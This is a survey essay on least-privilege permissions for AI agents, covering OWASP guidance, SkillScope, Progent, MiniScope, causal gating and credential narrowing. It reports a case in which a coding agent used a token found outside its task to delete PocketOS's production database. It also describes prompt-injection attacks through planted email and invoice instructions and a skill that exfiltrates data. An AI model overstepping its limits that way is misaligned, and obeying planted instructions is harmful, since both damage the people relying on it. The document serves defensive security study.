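Functionality corresponds to the agent's tools, and permissions cover much of the rest, including its credentials. Autonomy is different, because an assistant that needs the user's approval before it sends a message may have exactly the same tools and scopes as one that can send it alone. Saltzer and Schroeder would have called this approval requirement separation of privilege, meaning that two keys are needed instead of one, and they treated it as independent of least privilege. OWASP's term "excessive agency" covers both, which is convenient for developers but makes it easy to believe that an approval button reduces what the agent can reach.

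In December 2025, OWASP (2025) announced a separate list of risks for agents. It includes tool misuse and, separately, identity and privilege abuse, which OWASP illustrates with leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this abuse as agents unintentionally reusing, escalating or leaking access they have inherited. Listing it separately is sensible, since an agent with a short and well-chosen list of tools can still do great harm with somebody else's credentials. The list also introduced the phrase "least agency", which *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide by the security company Aikido, defines as giving an agent only the autonomy it requires for safe, bounded tasks.

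### A program without a fixed job

Applying any of these definitions requires knowing what a task needs. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the usual ways of finding this out don't work for agents. An Android app generally has one purpose, so its developer can choose the permissions and an analyst can check them against the code. With an agent, they write, "there is no app developer and there is no app". The user makes a request in plain language, and the agent in effect makes up a new program for each request.

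One example is a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, and say that the work is done. The least-privilege policy for this task lets the agent open issue 745 and write in the comment box, but not touch anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request.

The user then asks for a summary of issue 745. The agent should no longer be able to write comments, so the policy has to change. One option is to wipe the agent's memory of the conversation and create a new policy from scratch, which is secure but discards information the agent could have used. The other is to adjust the existing policy while the agent's memory still contains text from the issue page, which a stranger may have written. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this second option an open research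 problem.

An agent's needs can also grow partway through a task for good reasons. Issue 745 may turn out to depend on another issue, and a helpful agent would read both. An instruction planted by an attacker looks the same, since in both cases something on the page leads the agent to do more than the user literally asked. Christodorescu and colleagues say the two cases differ in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents are poor at keeping track of where instructions came from.

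The right unit of permission for a browser agent is unclear. The agent acts by clicking and typing, but a rule about clicks is useless because a click at the same spot may open a message on one page and close an account on another.

If Stowaway, the tool that compared Android apps' permissions with their code, were applied to the email assistant, it would find code that can call every connected tool and would classify every permission the assistant has as needed. The code gives an upper limit on what the assistant may need over its whole life, but almost no information about what it needs for the budget meeting.

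The difficulty is more serious the more freely users can choose what to ask of the agent. An assistant built only to summarise new mail at seven each morning needs only a tool for reading mail.

Other researchers emphasise how much of operating system security carries over to agents. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the language model to an untrusted user, its tools to the functions an operating system offers to programs, and the software that runs the agent to the kernel. They examined four agents that run on the user's own machine and can install extensions: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. All four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's working memory, and checked access to files at the same level of privilege as the code that handles incoming text. OpenSSH worked in roughly this way before its developers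 split it into parts with different privileges, which is a well-known remedy. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques could mitigate many of the flaws, though some of what these agents do remains insecure by design.

The study covers only the most popular agent in each of four categories and excludes coding agents, which the researchers consider more tightly controlled, so its findings don't describe agents in general. Still, it makes a good case that much of the current trouble with agents comes from neglecting old lessons.

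The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Pirch and colleagues focus mostly on enforcing a limit, and for that purpose an agent's tool calls are as easy to intercept as a program's requests to its kernel. Christodorescu and colleagues ask what the limit should be. Pirch and colleagues run into this problem too when they note that the same extension can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the surrounding text.

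### Skills that do more than the user asked

These extensions are often *skills*, which are packages that teach an agent to do a job. A skill contains a short description, a file of instructions in ordinary language and sometimes scripts for the agent to run. Users download skills from public marketplaces, much as they download phone apps.

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill named "deep-work", whose stated purpose is to record periods of concentrated work on the user's own machine and chart them. A user might ask for a chart of her past seven days. The skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside account on the messaging service Telegram and to collect details of the machine, its network settings and the history of typed commands.

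An outright ban on sending reports would be wrong, because another user may want her report sent. Wu and colleagues therefore define over-privilege relative to a request. An action *a* counts as over-privileged under a prompt *p* if it is of a sensitive type and at least one of two conditions holds:

OverPriv(*a*, *p*) = Sensitive(*a*) and (not Authorised(*a*, *p*) or Unnecessary(*a*, *p*))

Sensitive types of action include reading private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. An action is unnecessary if the agent can do what the user asked without it.

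To apply the definition, the tool SkillScope first builds a graph of everything the skill's instructions and scripts do, and a language model picks out actions that don't seem to fit the skill's description. SkillScope then generates requests that would lead the agent to those actions. For each request, it runs the skill twice in a sealed environment, once as written and once with the suspect action disabled. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the second run still completed the task.

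Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 skills, of which 68,312 remained after they removed duplicates and unusable files. SkillScope found suspect actions in 8,328 and confirmed over-privilege in 6,590, or 9.6% of the usable skills. To check the tool, they labelled 200 skills by hand, half of them over-privileged, and SkillScope achieved an F1 score of 94.53%. (F1 combines the share of flagged skills that deserve the flag with the share of bad skills that the tool finds.)

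That F1 score is less reassuring for the marketplaces, because over-privileged skills made up half of the test set but are much rarer there. Suppose the tool misses 5.5% of over-privileged skills and wrongly flags 5.5% of the others, which would give about the reported score on the test set. It would then flag 9.6% of the whole collection if only about 4.7% of the skills were over-privileged, and slightly more than half of its flags would be false alarms. The tool's actual mix of errors may produce fewer false alarms, but the F1 score alone can't rule this case out.

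The definition raises the figure by counting a skill for one unnecessary action under one generated request, so the 6,590 include careless skills as well as malicious ones. It also lowers the figure, because SkillScope counts what a skill does rather than what it can access. A skill that can access all the user's files but opens only the right one isn't in the 9.6%, although it has far too much access by Saltzer and Schroeder's rule. The Android study, by contrast, would have passed the torch app that uploads contacts, which SkillScope's definition is designed to catch. Because the two studies measure different things, the drop from a third of Android apps to a tenth of agent skills doesn't show an improvement.

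### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking-management software for car-rental firms. Most of what is known about the agent's actions comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Crane, published the next day.

The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the *staging* environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential that didn't match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a token in a file unrelated to its task.

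Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it was valid for every operation in Railway's programming interface, including `volumeDelete`. The agent sent one request, Railway's server accepted it, and nine seconds later the production data was gone. The backups that Railway kept with the volume were apparently gone too. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect their cars.

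Both companies confirmed that the data was recovered, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of his contact with Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the restoration as apparently complete. According to Railway, the ordinary backups had only looked unavailable, because deleting the volume had also marked them as deleted.

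Nobody had given this agent a tool for deleting volumes, but it had a command line, which lets an agent send any request to any server it can reach, using any credential it can read. Developers routinely give coding agents a command line, so a reviewer checking this agent's tools might have noticed nothing wrong. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent's authority extended to the whole business even though its permissions looked modest.

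Several restrictions might have helped:

| Restriction | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|
| A token valid only for domain operations | prevents it |
| A token valid for only one environment | prevents it only if that environment is not production |
| No access for the agent to files outside its task | prevents it, unless another usable token is within reach |
| A confirmation that only a person can give | prevents it if the person reads the question |
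| A 48-hour delay before deletion | lets the owner undo it |
| A written rule against destructive commands | none; the agent already had one |

The first answer is the best single one. If the token had been limited to domains, the request would have failed wherever the agent had found the token and whatever it was trying to do, and Crane could still have done his own work with domains. By his account, the written rule in the last row forbade destructive *git* commands. Git is a system for tracking changes to code, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover storage. Even a rule that did cover storage might have failed, because a model may not follow a rule in its prompt.

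PocketOS could not easily have chosen that token, however. Crane claimed that every Railway token was in effect root. Abdelwahab disputed this in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He said Railway had tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, as well as OAuth access for outside applications, and that PocketOS's token was of the broadest type. He conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. *Empty Pockets*, an article on The Daily WTF, a site that collects software failures, reports that a project token, the narrowest its writer found, could do anything within one environment when tested. A script that managed domains in production would therefore have needed a token that could also delete production data.

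Crane blamed Cursor for a safety feature that didn't work and Railway for its tokens, its backups and an interface that deleted data without requiring confirmation. Railway accepted part of this criticism. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, while the programming interface carried them out at once. Railway had disclosed this difference. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum about another customer's loss on 13 April, an employee explained that the delay applied only to the website and pointed to a warning in the documentation. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the delay to the programming interface, and its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) gives the incident as the reason. Cooper nevertheless attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" that the customer had given a token with full permissions.

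The Daily WTF agreed that Railway's tokens were too coarse, but also blamed PocketOS. The company had left a powerful key in plain text where an agent could find it, had not read the documentation on backups, and had stopped keeping recent copies elsewhere. The article was sceptical of Crane's demand for confirmations, since few cloud providers ask for them when a program presents a valid credential. It also dismissed the "confession" in Crane's title, in which the model listed the rules it had broken. A model asked to explain itself produces a plausible explanation from the text it has been given, so the confession is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

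Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to production. If Crane's account is right, there was no such decision. He had given the agent a task in staging and left a key where the agent could find it. This is more worrying, because a company can have a sound policy about which systems its agents may use and still make the same mistake. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

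Railway proposes that agents use its MCP server, which offers them a fixed set of tools and leaves no token on the user's disk. Abdelwahab overstated the protection in writing that an agent using the server cannot go rogue. A fixed set of tools may still include a dangerous one, and the server does not stop an agent with a command line from using an old token it finds.

### What the guidance recommends

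According to Wu and colleagues, the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines least privilege as limiting users, and processes acting on their behalf, to the minimum access necessary for their assigned tasks. This definition already covers agents such as the email assistant, which is a process acting on behalf of a user. But it assumes that somebody has assigned the task in a form that lets an administrator work out the necessary access.

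Google's guidance for Android app developers, *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, is more concrete. It recommends strictly limiting the model's tools and Android permissions, giving each tool one specific function, and requiring human approval for every high-impact operation. These measures correspond almost exactly to OWASP's three root causes. With them, the email assistant would read mail with a tool that can't delete it, have access to only one mailbox, and ask the user before sending anything.

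The PocketOS agent would have needed a further safeguard, because nobody had assigned it the dangerous permission. Surapani and colleagues recommend that organisations keep an inventory of their agents, listing which tools each can call, which data can influence it, which sub-agents it can create and who is accountable for it. They also recommend replacing standing credentials with short-lived ones. They warn that a burdensome registration process will drive people to run agents without telling anyone, often using shared keys or locally stored credentials, so the approved route has to be easier.

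## How can permissions be fitted to a task stated in plain language?

A person or program has to turn a user's request into permissions that ordinary code can enforce. The methods differ mainly in when this happens. A developer can write rules before any user makes a request, a program can predict the permissions from the wording of the request, or a controller can release tools one at a time as the work proceeds. Software can also remove data from a tool call after the agent has composed it. Later decisions can use more information about what the task needs, but more of that information comes from messages, web pages and files that strangers may have written.

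### Rules checked at every tool call

A *policy* is a set of rules that determines which tool calls are allowed, and ordinary code outside the model checks those rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a language for writing policies for agents. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern. It can also specify whether, after a refusal, the system stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so that the agent can try something else.

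In their example, a user tells an assistant to carry out the to-do list in an email from alice@gmail.com. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Once the agent has read the list and looked up the account name, the policy looks like this in simplified notation:

```
allow search_emails   when sender == "alice@gmail.com"
                       and subject == "TODOs for the week"
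allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails     when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg  when to == "alice"
```

Before each call runs, a checker looks up the rules for that tool. It applies the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks the call if none matches. One of the twenty emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the checker finds no rule for `send_email` and blocks the call, but the agent can still post the summary.

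A developer can write the rules that hold for every task, which Shi and colleagues call generic policies. A language model writes the task-specific rules, such as the four above, because no developer could write them in advance. The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything else, and proposes changes as the agent works.

An attacker's email might influence those later proposals. Progent therefore compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. If *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy *P′* allows nothing that the old one did not and takes effect automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the Slack tool was an expansion, while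 restricting it to messages to `alice` was a narrowing.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office assistants. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark, ASB. The agent completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. In these tests the system automatically approved every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

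The first policy accounted for most of the reduction. Without any later updates, it lowered the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%, because many of the requests stated their goal clearly enough. Not every request will, and the to-do list is an obvious exception.

Only 6% of the updates were expansions, which Shi and colleagues take as evidence that approval would require little effort from users. The figure is probably low partly because a hand-written generic policy already allowed harmless tools that only read data, so the agent never had to request those.

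Checking the rules doesn't require a model, but creating and updating the policy does, which adds time and expense to every task. It takes one model call to write the first policy, another after each tool call to determine whether the policy needs updating, and sometimes a third to write the update.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes *Progent*, arguing that people make mistakes when they write such rules by hand, and that updates by a language model introduce new weaknesses because they rely on a well-worded prompt. It recommends that a separate model evaluate each update in isolation. The solver partly addresses this criticism by preventing a manipulated model from widening the policy silently, but the approver still has to judge whether an expansion is legitimate.

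*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of the software kits used to build agents, reports that the kits' default settings commonly control which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call. Developers who want a check on every call generally have to add one.

### Permissions derived from the request

Online services already divide access into scopes, so one approach is to choose among those. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) arranges tool calls into groups of permissions and looks for the smallest set that covers a task. Some scopes contain others, as permission to manage a calendar usually includes permission to read it, so scopes can be ordered from narrow to broad. Where this order leaves a choice open, MiniScope uses an integer program, which takes a table of penalties and finds the combination of yes-or-no decisions with the lowest total.

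The costs can matter more than the order. Suppose a task requires reading one email, and the service offers two suitable scopes. Scope *A* covers mail and contacts, and scope *B* covers mail and calendar. Let *x* be 1 for a scope that the system grants and 0 for one that it doesn't, and let *w* be the cost of each. The program then minimises

*w*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*x*<sub>B</sub>, subject to *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub> ≥ 1.

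If contacts carry a higher penalty than the calendar, it grants *B*, and if the calendar carries the higher penalty, it grants *A*. This invented example is simpler than a real catalogue of scopes. Both scopes are minimal because neither contains the other and the task fails without one of them. Both therefore satisfy the principle of least privilege, and whoever set the penalties determines which one is granted. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that *MiniScope* does not discuss whether its optimum is unique.

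Another approach is to predict the permissions from the words of the request. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that grants a permission only if three components agree:

- a *role ceiling*, which lists everything the user's department may ever do;
- a *classifier*, a small model that reads the task description and predicts which permissions it needs;
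- a set of *prohibitions* on dangerous combinations, drawn from the company's written policy.

An outside service then gives the agent credentials for only the permissions that remain. The agent has no part in the decision.

The dataset contained 600 work requests from six departments of an invented company, each labelled with which of fifteen permissions it needs. Noyan used 500 of them to train the classifier and 100 to test it. The classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Training took about fourteen minutes. Noyan compared the classifier with a simple word-frequency method and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model that was given only six examples.

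| Method | Tasks given an unneeded permission | Tasks denied a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |

Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the fifteen kinds. Before the experiments, Noyan set two conditions for using such a system to block tasks in a real company. Precision had to be at least 0.90, and fewer than 10% of tasks could be denied a permission they needed. No configuration met both. With stricter thresholds, RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.941 but wrongly restricted 27% of tasks. With the loosest thresholds, Haiku wrongly restricted 10% of tasks at a precision of 0.697.

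In the paper's main result, the full system eliminates 84.4% of the "attack surface", compared with 27.9% for the role ceiling alone. This score is the share of an agent's fifteen possible permissions that the system removes, with riskier permissions weighted more heavily. It includes permissions removed by mistake, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. Noyan warns that the score must be read alongside wrongful denials, which affected 23% of tasks in the full system. Adding the role ceiling to the classifier raised the score by 0.2 percentage points, but only because it removed two permissions that the tasks needed.

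The prohibitions had no effect when added to the classifier, and without it they removed too many permissions. One rule barred web requests by any agent that could also read uploaded files. Because every department's ceiling included uploaded files, this blocked 28 of the 90 tasks in Data and Analytics, none of which needed both permissions. Noyan suggests applying a prohibition only when an agent tries to use the second permission of a forbidden pair, but did not test this.

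Better classifiers might not help much, because some of the permissions are too broad. One, `database_read`, accounted for 34% of the remaining excess when weighted by risk. If one permission covers both a product list and the payroll, no classifier can grant access to the list without also granting access to the payroll.

Noyan did not time the two models side by side. Published measurements suggest that Haiku takes 0.6 to 1 second to begin its answer, and that a model like RoBERTa takes tens to several hundred milliseconds. Both delays are small compared with the time an agent takes to do a job.

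Noyan argues that companies no longer have to rely on broad roles when an agent does the work, because the agent receives its tasks as text that a program can read. This is a good answer to the office role with 40 tasks, but at RoBERTa's rate of wrongful denial, about eight of them would still fail or need a person to step in.

### Tools revealed one step at a time

A system can also wait until each step to decide which tools the agent may use. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes *risk-aware causal gating*, which shows the agent only the tools it needs next. Developers first describe each tool in a contract that lists the facts the tool requires and produces, its level of risk and, for risky tools, the authorisation it needs. The contract for `send_email`, for example, requires the fact `recipient_confirmed`.

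Before each step, the system does the following:

1. If the agent has reached the goal, it shows no tools.
2. Otherwise it finds the lowest-scoring chain of tools that leads from the present state to the goal.
3. It selects the tools at the start of that chain that can already run.
4. It hides any risky tool whose authorisation is missing.
5. If nothing is left, it shows the least risky tool that can obtain the missing authorisation. If there is no such tool, it stops and requests outside help.

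The score of a chain is the number of tools in it plus λ times their total risk, where a low-risk tool counts 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The operator chooses λ. At λ = 2, one high-risk tool scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system prefers any chain of up to eight low-risk tools. At λ = 0.5, the same tool scores 3, so the system often chooses it over a longer chain of low-risk tools.

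For the request "Reply to Dana's budget email and send it", the chain of steps is search, read, draft and send. The sending tool is visible to the agent only at the last step, and not at all if the user asks for a summary instead.

Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 simulated tasks with a registry of 100 tools, 26 of them risky. The agent was a simple program that always obeyed a planted instruction if it could see the relevant tool, which is the worst case.

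| What the agent sees | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that succeed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best match the request's words | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| All that can run now | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| The next tool in the shortest chain | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Gated tools, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0% | 89% |
| Gated tools, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

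They repeated the comparison between the shortest chain and gating, using seven language models instead of the simple program. All seven gave the same results, 25% and 0%. Gating increased the amount of text the models processed by about 17%, from an average of 2,101 tokens (short pieces of text) per task to 2,456, because it sometimes adds a step to get authorisation.

The zeros follow from the design, since an agent can't call a tool that the system refuses to run. The 25% also results from the test's design, because 20 of the 80 tasks written to tempt the agent contained a dangerous shortcut. Iyer and Babu acknowledge this, and that they wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves. Their most useful result is that attacks succeeded 25% of the time, even with gating, when they let the planted text forge the authorisation. The protection therefore depends on who can set a fact such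 as `recipient_confirmed`.

Gating also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Each test task came with its goal already written as a fact, such as `email_sent`. In ordinary use, a person or program would first have to translate the user's sentence into that form. Gating controls only which tools the agent can see, so an agent that can see the sending tool could still choose the wrong recipient.

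### Trimming the data in each call

A legitimate call to a legitimate tool may still include more personal data than the tool needs. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, give the example of a user who asks about the weather near her oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. The agent sends the hospital's name and full address to a weather service that needs only the city. A policy like Progent's would have to either let the call through with the unneeded data or block a legitimate request.

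Li and Xu gave twenty everyday requests to three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary sensitive data. Explicit instructions to protect privacy reduced the share to 36% for GPT-4o, but only to 76% for Llama.

Their program, ToolMinimize, intercepts a call after the agent has composed it. It looks for sensitive items, decides which of them the tool needs, and rewrites the rest. It can delete an optional field, replace an address with a city, insert a placeholder or round off map coordinates. To measure the exposure, it adds up a score for each item:

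cost = sensitivity × exposure × necessity

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company with no data-protection contract. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In the weather call, the hospital's name scores 4 and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. After the program changes the location to "New York, NY", the total is 0.

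The tool's developer decides the minimum by marking which data each field needs. Without these marks, the program treats required fields as necessary and optional ones as unnecessary, with some special rules for common tools such as weather and maps.

On 307 calls from live models, ToolMinimize reduced the total cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model, with a median delay of 1.77 milliseconds. An optional check by a language model, which can remove irrelevant details from the body of a message, raised the reduction to between 85% and 96% but took about 800 milliseconds per call.

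Li and Xu report that 100% of the rewritten calls remained valid, but "valid" means only that the arguments had the right form and kept the required minimum. When they ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave an equivalent result. In the other four, all map searches, the program had removed the address. The reductions also count only the data that ToolMinimize detects. Its standard version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and passed on the rest unchanged.

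### An invoice the agent has not read

Suppose a user tells her assistant, "Pay the invoice in my inbox and tell my flatmate." The request is short and clear, and every tool it requires is easy to name. The smallest policy for it would look something like this:

```
allow search_mail    when query == "invoice"
allow read_message   when id in search_results
allow pay            when payee == ? and amount == ?
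allow send_message   when to == "sam@example.com"
```

The system can fill in the flatmate's address from the user's contacts. The two question marks, for the payee and the amount, are harder to fill in because those details are in an invoice that the agent hasn't read yet and that someone other than the user wrote.

The permissions a task needs, written *N*(*t*) earlier, now depend on a document *d*, so the notation becomes *N*(*t*, *d*). If the invoice is from the electricity company for £84.50, the only payment the task needs permission to make is £84.50 to that company. But before the agent reads the invoice, the smallest set of permissions sure to be sufficient is the union of *N*(*t*, *d*) over every invoice that might be there, which includes permission to pay any amount to anyone.

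Setting permissions after the agent has read the invoice gives exact values, but it lets whoever wrote the invoice choose them. Suppose a Progent policy first allows `pay` without conditions, and the system then adds the payee and amount from the invoice. Because the new policy allows far fewer calls, Progent's solver classifies the change as a narrowing and applies it without approval. A fraudulent invoice would produce an equally narrow policy, with the fraudster as the only permitted payee. If the first policy instead leaves out `pay`, adding it later is an expansion, and somebody has a chance to notice the wrong name.

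Iyer and Babu's method handles the payment more cautiously. It hides the transfer tool until a trusted step has set the fact `payment_confirmed`, and the text of an email cannot set it. In practice, the trusted step may well be a question to the user. The message to the flatmate is less secure. In their test, reading an email was enough to set `recipient_confirmed`, which makes sense for a reply to Dana because the message header contains her address. Here, the agent reads the electricity company's invoice and then writes to the flatmate. Taken literally, the contract would release the sending tool because the agent had opened the company's message.

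The user could settle some of this beforehand with a list of regular payees and a limit:

`allow pay when payee in known_payees and amount <= 150`

This rule needs no information from the invoice, and it limits the loss on any one payment to £150, which can only go to someone she already pays. It still allows more than the task needs, since the agent could pay the wrong company or overpay the right one. It also blocks the payment if the invoice is from a plumber she has hired for the first time. The user still has to give approval, but she gives it earlier, when she approves the list of payees, rather than for this particular payment.

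No method can therefore determine the minimum permissions for this request in advance. Someone has to either trust the invoice or ask a person who knows what she owes and will read the question. The general dilemma, as Parkinson and colleagues describe it, is that useful agents need authority that can change during a task. Many ordinary requests have this form, including "book the hotel Dana suggested" and "fix the bug described in this report".

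The flatmate may need to know the amount so that he can pay his half, but the message to him doesn't need to include the account number. The standard version of ToolMinimize treats the body of a message as necessary and would leave the number in. The slower version, which uses a language model, might remove it.

### Narrowing a credential as it is passed on

The assistant may hand the payment to a sub-agent that specialises in finance. The sub-agent's permissions should cover only this payment, even if the assistant's cover more. So the assistant needs a credential that it can narrow but the sub-agent can't widen.

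*Macaroons*, a kind of credential that Surapani and colleagues discuss, work this way. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions and a signature. The bank creates the first signature from a secret key *k*, and each new restriction *r* changes it:

*s*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(*k*, identifier)

*s*<sub>1</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>)

*s*<sub>2</sub> = *H*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub>)

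*H* is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Suppose *r*<sub>1</sub> is "payments only" and *r*<sub>2</sub> is "£84.50 to the electricity company, once". The assistant gives the sub-agent the identifier, both restrictions and *s*<sub>2</sub>. The sub-agent can add a third restriction by computing *s*<sub>3</sub>. It would need *s*<sub>1</sub> to remove the second restriction, and it can't work out *s*<sub>1</sub> from *s*<sub>2</sub>. The bank knows *k*, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that the payment satisfies every restriction.

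The restrictions work only if the bank understands them. The assistant also still has *s*<sub>1</sub>, so if the sub-agent can read the assistant's memory, it can take the broader credential. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) deals with a similar problem in CapScope, a system for coding agents. CapScope sets a ceiling on the whole task's permissions before the agent reads any project files. When the agent delegates, it proposes how much access the sub-agent should get, and the sub-agent derives its access from the ceiling. Sub-agents that run in the same process need separate stores for their permissions.

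Existing standards support parts of this arrangement. Most of the assessments in this table come from Surapani and colleagues:

| Mechanism | Status | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | widely used standard | limits a token to types of access, a service and a lifetime |
| Rich Authorization Requests | extension of OAuth | adds structured details of a particular transaction |
| Token exchange | extension of OAuth | lets one service act on a user's behalf at another |
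| MCP's scope rules | part of the MCP specification | an agent starts with few scopes and requests more when needed |
| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | draft | treats the agent as a program with delegated authority and preserves the user's context |
| Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens | early proposal | binds each step of a delegation to limited access and a record of where it came from |

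Rich Authorization Requests let a token specify the payee and the amount, so the invoice problem isn't caused by an inability to describe payments precisely. According to Surapani and colleagues, the standards lack a way to tie a task in natural language to the chain of decisions that follows and to the final action. If the assistant took the payee from a fraudulent invoice, every narrower copy of its credential would also list the fraudster as the payee.

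Surapani and colleagues suggest controlling operations according to their risk. An agent can use a token with narrow permissions for harmless reading, a server should check riskier operations itself, and the user should approve payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

Permissions should also end with the task. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over the lifetime of a grant. The word "once" in the macaroon's second restriction stops the sub-agent from paying again later, provided that the bank keeps count of payments.

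### Whether a withheld credential can be misused

The case for deciding permissions before work starts rests on Noyan's argument, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, that an agent cannot misuse a credential that is absent from its context, however well it reasons or evades controls. The later evaluation repeats this argument and concludes that the protection should hold as agents become more capable.

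Withholding a credential prevents an agent from using it, almost by definition. But a company mainly cares about preventing an outcome, such as the deletion of its database, and more than one credential may permit that. To prevent the deletion, every credential that allows it must be out of the agent's reach. The PocketOS agent, for example, found a token that allowed such a deletion in a file unrelated to its task.

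The claim therefore holds only if the agent can't find another credential, and that does depend on the agent's ability. A more capable agent can search more files, recognise a key in an unfamiliar format, or exploit a bug to read another program's memory. It may not need a credential if it can persuade a colleague, or another program that has one, to act for it.

Noyan acknowledges some of this. The evaluation assumes that the classifier, the orchestrator (the software that assigns the work) and the service that issues credentials can be trusted. Noyan mentions that an attacker might get round the controls while the agent is running, and warns that the classifier will grant too much if someone tampers with the task description. However, the evaluation tested all three components only on legitimate requests. No agent carried out the tasks or searched for other credentials, so the evaluation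 did not test the claim about more capable agents.

Noyan argues more convincingly that the classifier doesn't have to become more capable along with the agent, since it reads the user's request and never has to judge the agent's reasoning. But the agent's surroundings can become less safe as the agent improves, because a more capable agent may find a key that a weaker one would have overlooked.

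Noyan proposes creating a fresh agent for each task, giving it only the credentials for that task, and shutting it down afterwards. This would help here because a new environment contains no keys left over from earlier work. But a coding agent still needs a copy of the project, and developers sometimes leave keys in project files. Someone has to remove those keys before the agent starts, or limit what each one can do in case the agent finds it.

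## Can people be relied on to grant only what is needed?

Even a system that sets permissions automatically, such as Progent, may ask the user for approval when an agent needs new access. This protects users only if they read the request, understand it and refuse when they should. The first large body of evidence on whether people do this came from phones.

### What phone users noticed

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported two studies of whether users benefited from the list of permissions that Android then showed before each installation. The researchers first surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They then met 25 users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a shopping-coupon app on their own phones. The researchers hid their interest in security so that participants would have no reason to be more careful than usual.

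In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the coffee shop, 4 of 24 participants had done so (a 25th was excluded because they had never installed an app without help). Ten others knew about the permissions list but didn't look at it, and the remaining ten had never noticed it. Three of those who knew about the list said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings, and Felt and colleagues suggested that people had tired of them.

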